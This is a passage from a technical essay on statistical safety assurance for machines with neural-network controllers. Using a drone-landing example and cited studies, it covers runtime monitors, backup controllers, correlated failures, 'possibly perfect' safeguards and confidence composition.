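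In the most extreme published case, a backup controller for a simulated hopping robot intervened at every one of 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, had paired a learning controller with this simple backup, which was designed to hold the robot near a balanced posture. The robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but apparently none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this result to the quality of the backup and the small set of states where it could be proven to work.

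### One in a thousand, twice

Suppose the drone's network would fail on one landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures. Multiplying these rates gives the target of one failure per million landings. Each rate looks easy to demonstrate on its own.

The multiplication is always valid if the miss rate refers to landings on which the network would fail. By the formula for failure-free testing, demonstrating that miss rate with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 such failures, all of them caught. The network fails once per 1,000 landings, so collecting 3,000 failures takes about 3 million landings, the same number needed to test the whole drone.

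Dividing the target differently between the network and the monitor doesn't reduce the number of landings needed. If the network fails at rate p and the monitor misses a fraction q of its failures, the test needs 3/q failures, and each failure takes 1/p landings on average. The total is 3/(pq), which is 3 million whenever pq is one in a million. A better network fails less often, which makes the monitor harder to test.

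One solution is to produce the failures artificially, by simulating them or by feeding the drone bad commands. Simulating three thousand failures might take an afternoon, but they have to resemble the failures that occur in use. If they leave out a kind that accounts for 1% of real failures, and the monitor misses all of that kind, those misses alone cause ten failures per million landings. The other solution is to prove that the monitor never misses a failure, which its simplicity makes easier.

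The backup can fail too. A more cautious monitor catches more failures but switches to the backup more often, so the backup must be more reliable. Suppose the engineer allows the backup half of the target, or 0.5 failures per million landings. If the monitor switches on one landing in 100, the backup may fail on at most one switch in 20,000. If it switches on every landing, as the hopping robot's monitor did at every step, the limit is one switch in two million.

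### When the layers fail together

Many calculations for layered systems use the rate at which the monitor fails on ordinary landings, not on landings where the network fails. The two rates are equal only if the failures are independent. Suppose the network and the monitor each fail on one landing in 1,000, but only in gusts, which affect 1% of landings. Each then fails on a tenth of gusty landings. Even if their failures within gusts are unrelated, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all landings, or 100 per million. Assuming independence across all landings would give one per million.

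In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli object to assuming that errors are independent in systems where several teams write versions of the same program and the computers take a majority vote. In their example, three versions run once a second, and each gives a wrong answer on one run in a million. If errors are independent, the chance that two versions fail on the same run at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

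Testing each version separately cannot show which figure is right. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure. An engineer could easily take that as evidence of independence and underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

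The best-known experiment on the question, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, compared 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but far more failures coincided than if the versions had failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments had similar results, but point out that such experiments can only study programs that fail fairly often. The experiments therefore cannot confirm independence for programs that almost never fail.

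Independence is easier to defend for physical faults, because engineers can give two computers separate power supplies and separate boxes. Two neural networks trained on the same landings have no comparable separation. If none of those landings involved icy rotors, neither network has learned to handle them.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed a later argument that does not assume failures are independent from one landing to the next. Their 2012 paper, which Bensalem and colleagues cite, is about systems in which one of two channels is "possibly perfect". For the drone, the network would be the complex channel, and the monitor and its backup would together form the simple one.

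Let p be the probability that the network fails on a landing, and let q be the probability that the simple channel contains any fault at all that could make it fail. A perfect channel never fails, so the drone can fail only if the simple channel is imperfect and the network fails. The failure probability is therefore at most

p × q.

This already assumes the worst case for shared failures, because it treats an imperfect safeguard as failing every time the network does. With p at one in 1,000, the drone meets its target if the engineer can justify 99.9% confidence that the safeguard is perfect, without measuring how often the safeguard fails.

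The argument still depends on a weaker kind of independence, in which learning that the safeguard is imperfect does not make a worse network more likely. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the specification overlooks ice, and that if it does, the safeguard is useless and the network fails on one landing in 100. This possibility alone contributes ten failures per million landings.

The resulting figure also averages over what the engineer doesn't know. If every drone carries the same safeguard, there is a 99.9% chance that the fleet has no failures of this kind, and a 0.1% chance that it has up to 1,000 per million landings. Confidence of 99.9% is hard to justify, because a machine-checked proof could remove most doubts about the code, but not about the specification, the model of the drone or the sensors. If the monitor reads the same faulty height sensor as the network, correct code won't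 prevent a failure.

A monitor that needs a learned vision system to locate the ground could hardly qualify as possibly perfect, because failures in neural networks are too easy to find.

### Adding up the parts

A safety case for the drone has to combine its guarantees about sensors, model, monitor and backup. The simplest way is again the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities and doesn't require independence. With four parts, each can have a quarter of the target, or 0.25 failures per million landings. To have 95% confidence in all four bounds, the engineer needs 98.75% confidence in each. Testing then takes 17.5 million clean landings, nearly six times as many as testing the whole drone. Splitting the target saves work only if evidence for some parts is easier to get, such as bench tests for a sensor or a proof for the monitor's code.

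Adding up risks over time loosens the guarantee even more. In Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping robot, each step had an allowed risk of one in 10,000, so the certified probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps was only 90%, though the robot stayed safe in every recorded run. The drone would need a limit of one in 600 million per decision. Their method can use a limit that small without extra computation because it assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve, but the guarantee then depends on that curve being accurate almost six standard deviations from its centre. An earlier method samples possible recoveries instead, and would need about 2.8 billion samples per decision to meet the same limit at 99% confidence.

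Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the argument differently, into a proof that the machine is safe if a component behaves as assumed and a proof that the component does. The perception contracts for camera-based controllers have this form. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply it to an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. They argue that the insulin controller is safe if a neural network predicts glucose accurately, and separately that the network does.

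The controller's half assumes accurate predictions, so the network's half has to guarantee them. In this example it doesn't quite, because the main requirement for the network limits only its average error. An average error of 5 milligrams per decilitre still allows an error of 100 on one prediction in 20. The healthy range is 70 to 180, so one such error could lead to a dangerous dose.

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues propose assumptions that real components can more easily meet. For example, a control program may miss some of its deadlines, but never more than three in a row. Under such assumptions, they calculate how far the machine can stray from its intended path. Their approach tolerates frequent small faults, but turning the result into a failure probability still requires knowing how often the program misses four deadlines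 in a row.

Confidence composition estimates during operation whether the assumptions hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use three steps:

1. Prove the closed loop safe under explicit assumptions, such as a range of starting states and a limit on sensor noise.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and adjust its estimates to match observed frequencies.
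3. Combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them if the proof needs all the assumptions.

The theorem limits the error of the combined estimate, provided that the assumptions are independent of each other once the combined estimate is known, but the limits are loose. Even if two monitors are perfectly calibrated and their outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the theorem allows the product to have an average error of one percentage point, which is 10,000 times the landing target.

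The measured errors were larger. The product of two monitors' estimates differed from the observed safety rate by an average of 13 percentage points for a simulated car climbing a hill and 11 for an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Estimates like these can help determine when a machine should switch to its backup, but they are far too coarse to certify that failures are rare.

### The two-step method

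Bensalem and colleagues argued in 2023 that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for machines with learned components, because formal verification could not handle large networks and testing could find faults but not show that none remained. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since an ordinary statistical test can give a valid bound for a fixed machine in fixed conditions. It is more convincing if it means that existing work cannot give useful bounds for real machines in open environments.

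One proposed method has two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole machine to find which errors of the learned component are dangerous. They then examine the component itself and use its statistical guarantees to derive guarantees for the whole machine. Before seeking any guarantee, they use verification and testing to find faults, and retrain the network until it stops improving.

The guarantee would then come from the network together with a monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs by how the network represents them internally and encloses each group in a box. It accepts the network's decision on a new input if the input falls in a box of cases the network got right, and rejects the decision if the input falls in a box of cases the network got wrong. One statistical bound limits the error rate within each box, and another limits how often inputs fall outside all the boxes.

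Bensalem and colleagues left the formula that combines these bounds for future work. A straightforward version would be loose. Suppose there are 1,000 good boxes, equally common in use, and N recorded inputs with no errors. Each box has only N/1,000 inputs, and all 1,000 bounds have to hold at once, so at 95% confidence the combined bound is about 9,900/N, compared with 3/N if the engineer ignores the boxes. The engineer would still have to convert this error rate per input into a failure rate per landing.

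The monitor could strengthen its guarantee by rejecting more inputs, but Bensalem and colleagues note that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network perfectly safe and useless.

Researchers have since demonstrated parts of this programme. The F-16 flights showed that a safeguard based on a simplified model can work on a real aircraft, but they gave no failure probability. Goodall and Belardinelli did give one for a learning controller in simulation, but their 10% bound for the hopping robot is 100,000 times the landing target. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), a research agenda, again relies on a verified safe controller and suggests using fast reachability calculations to decide when to switch to it.
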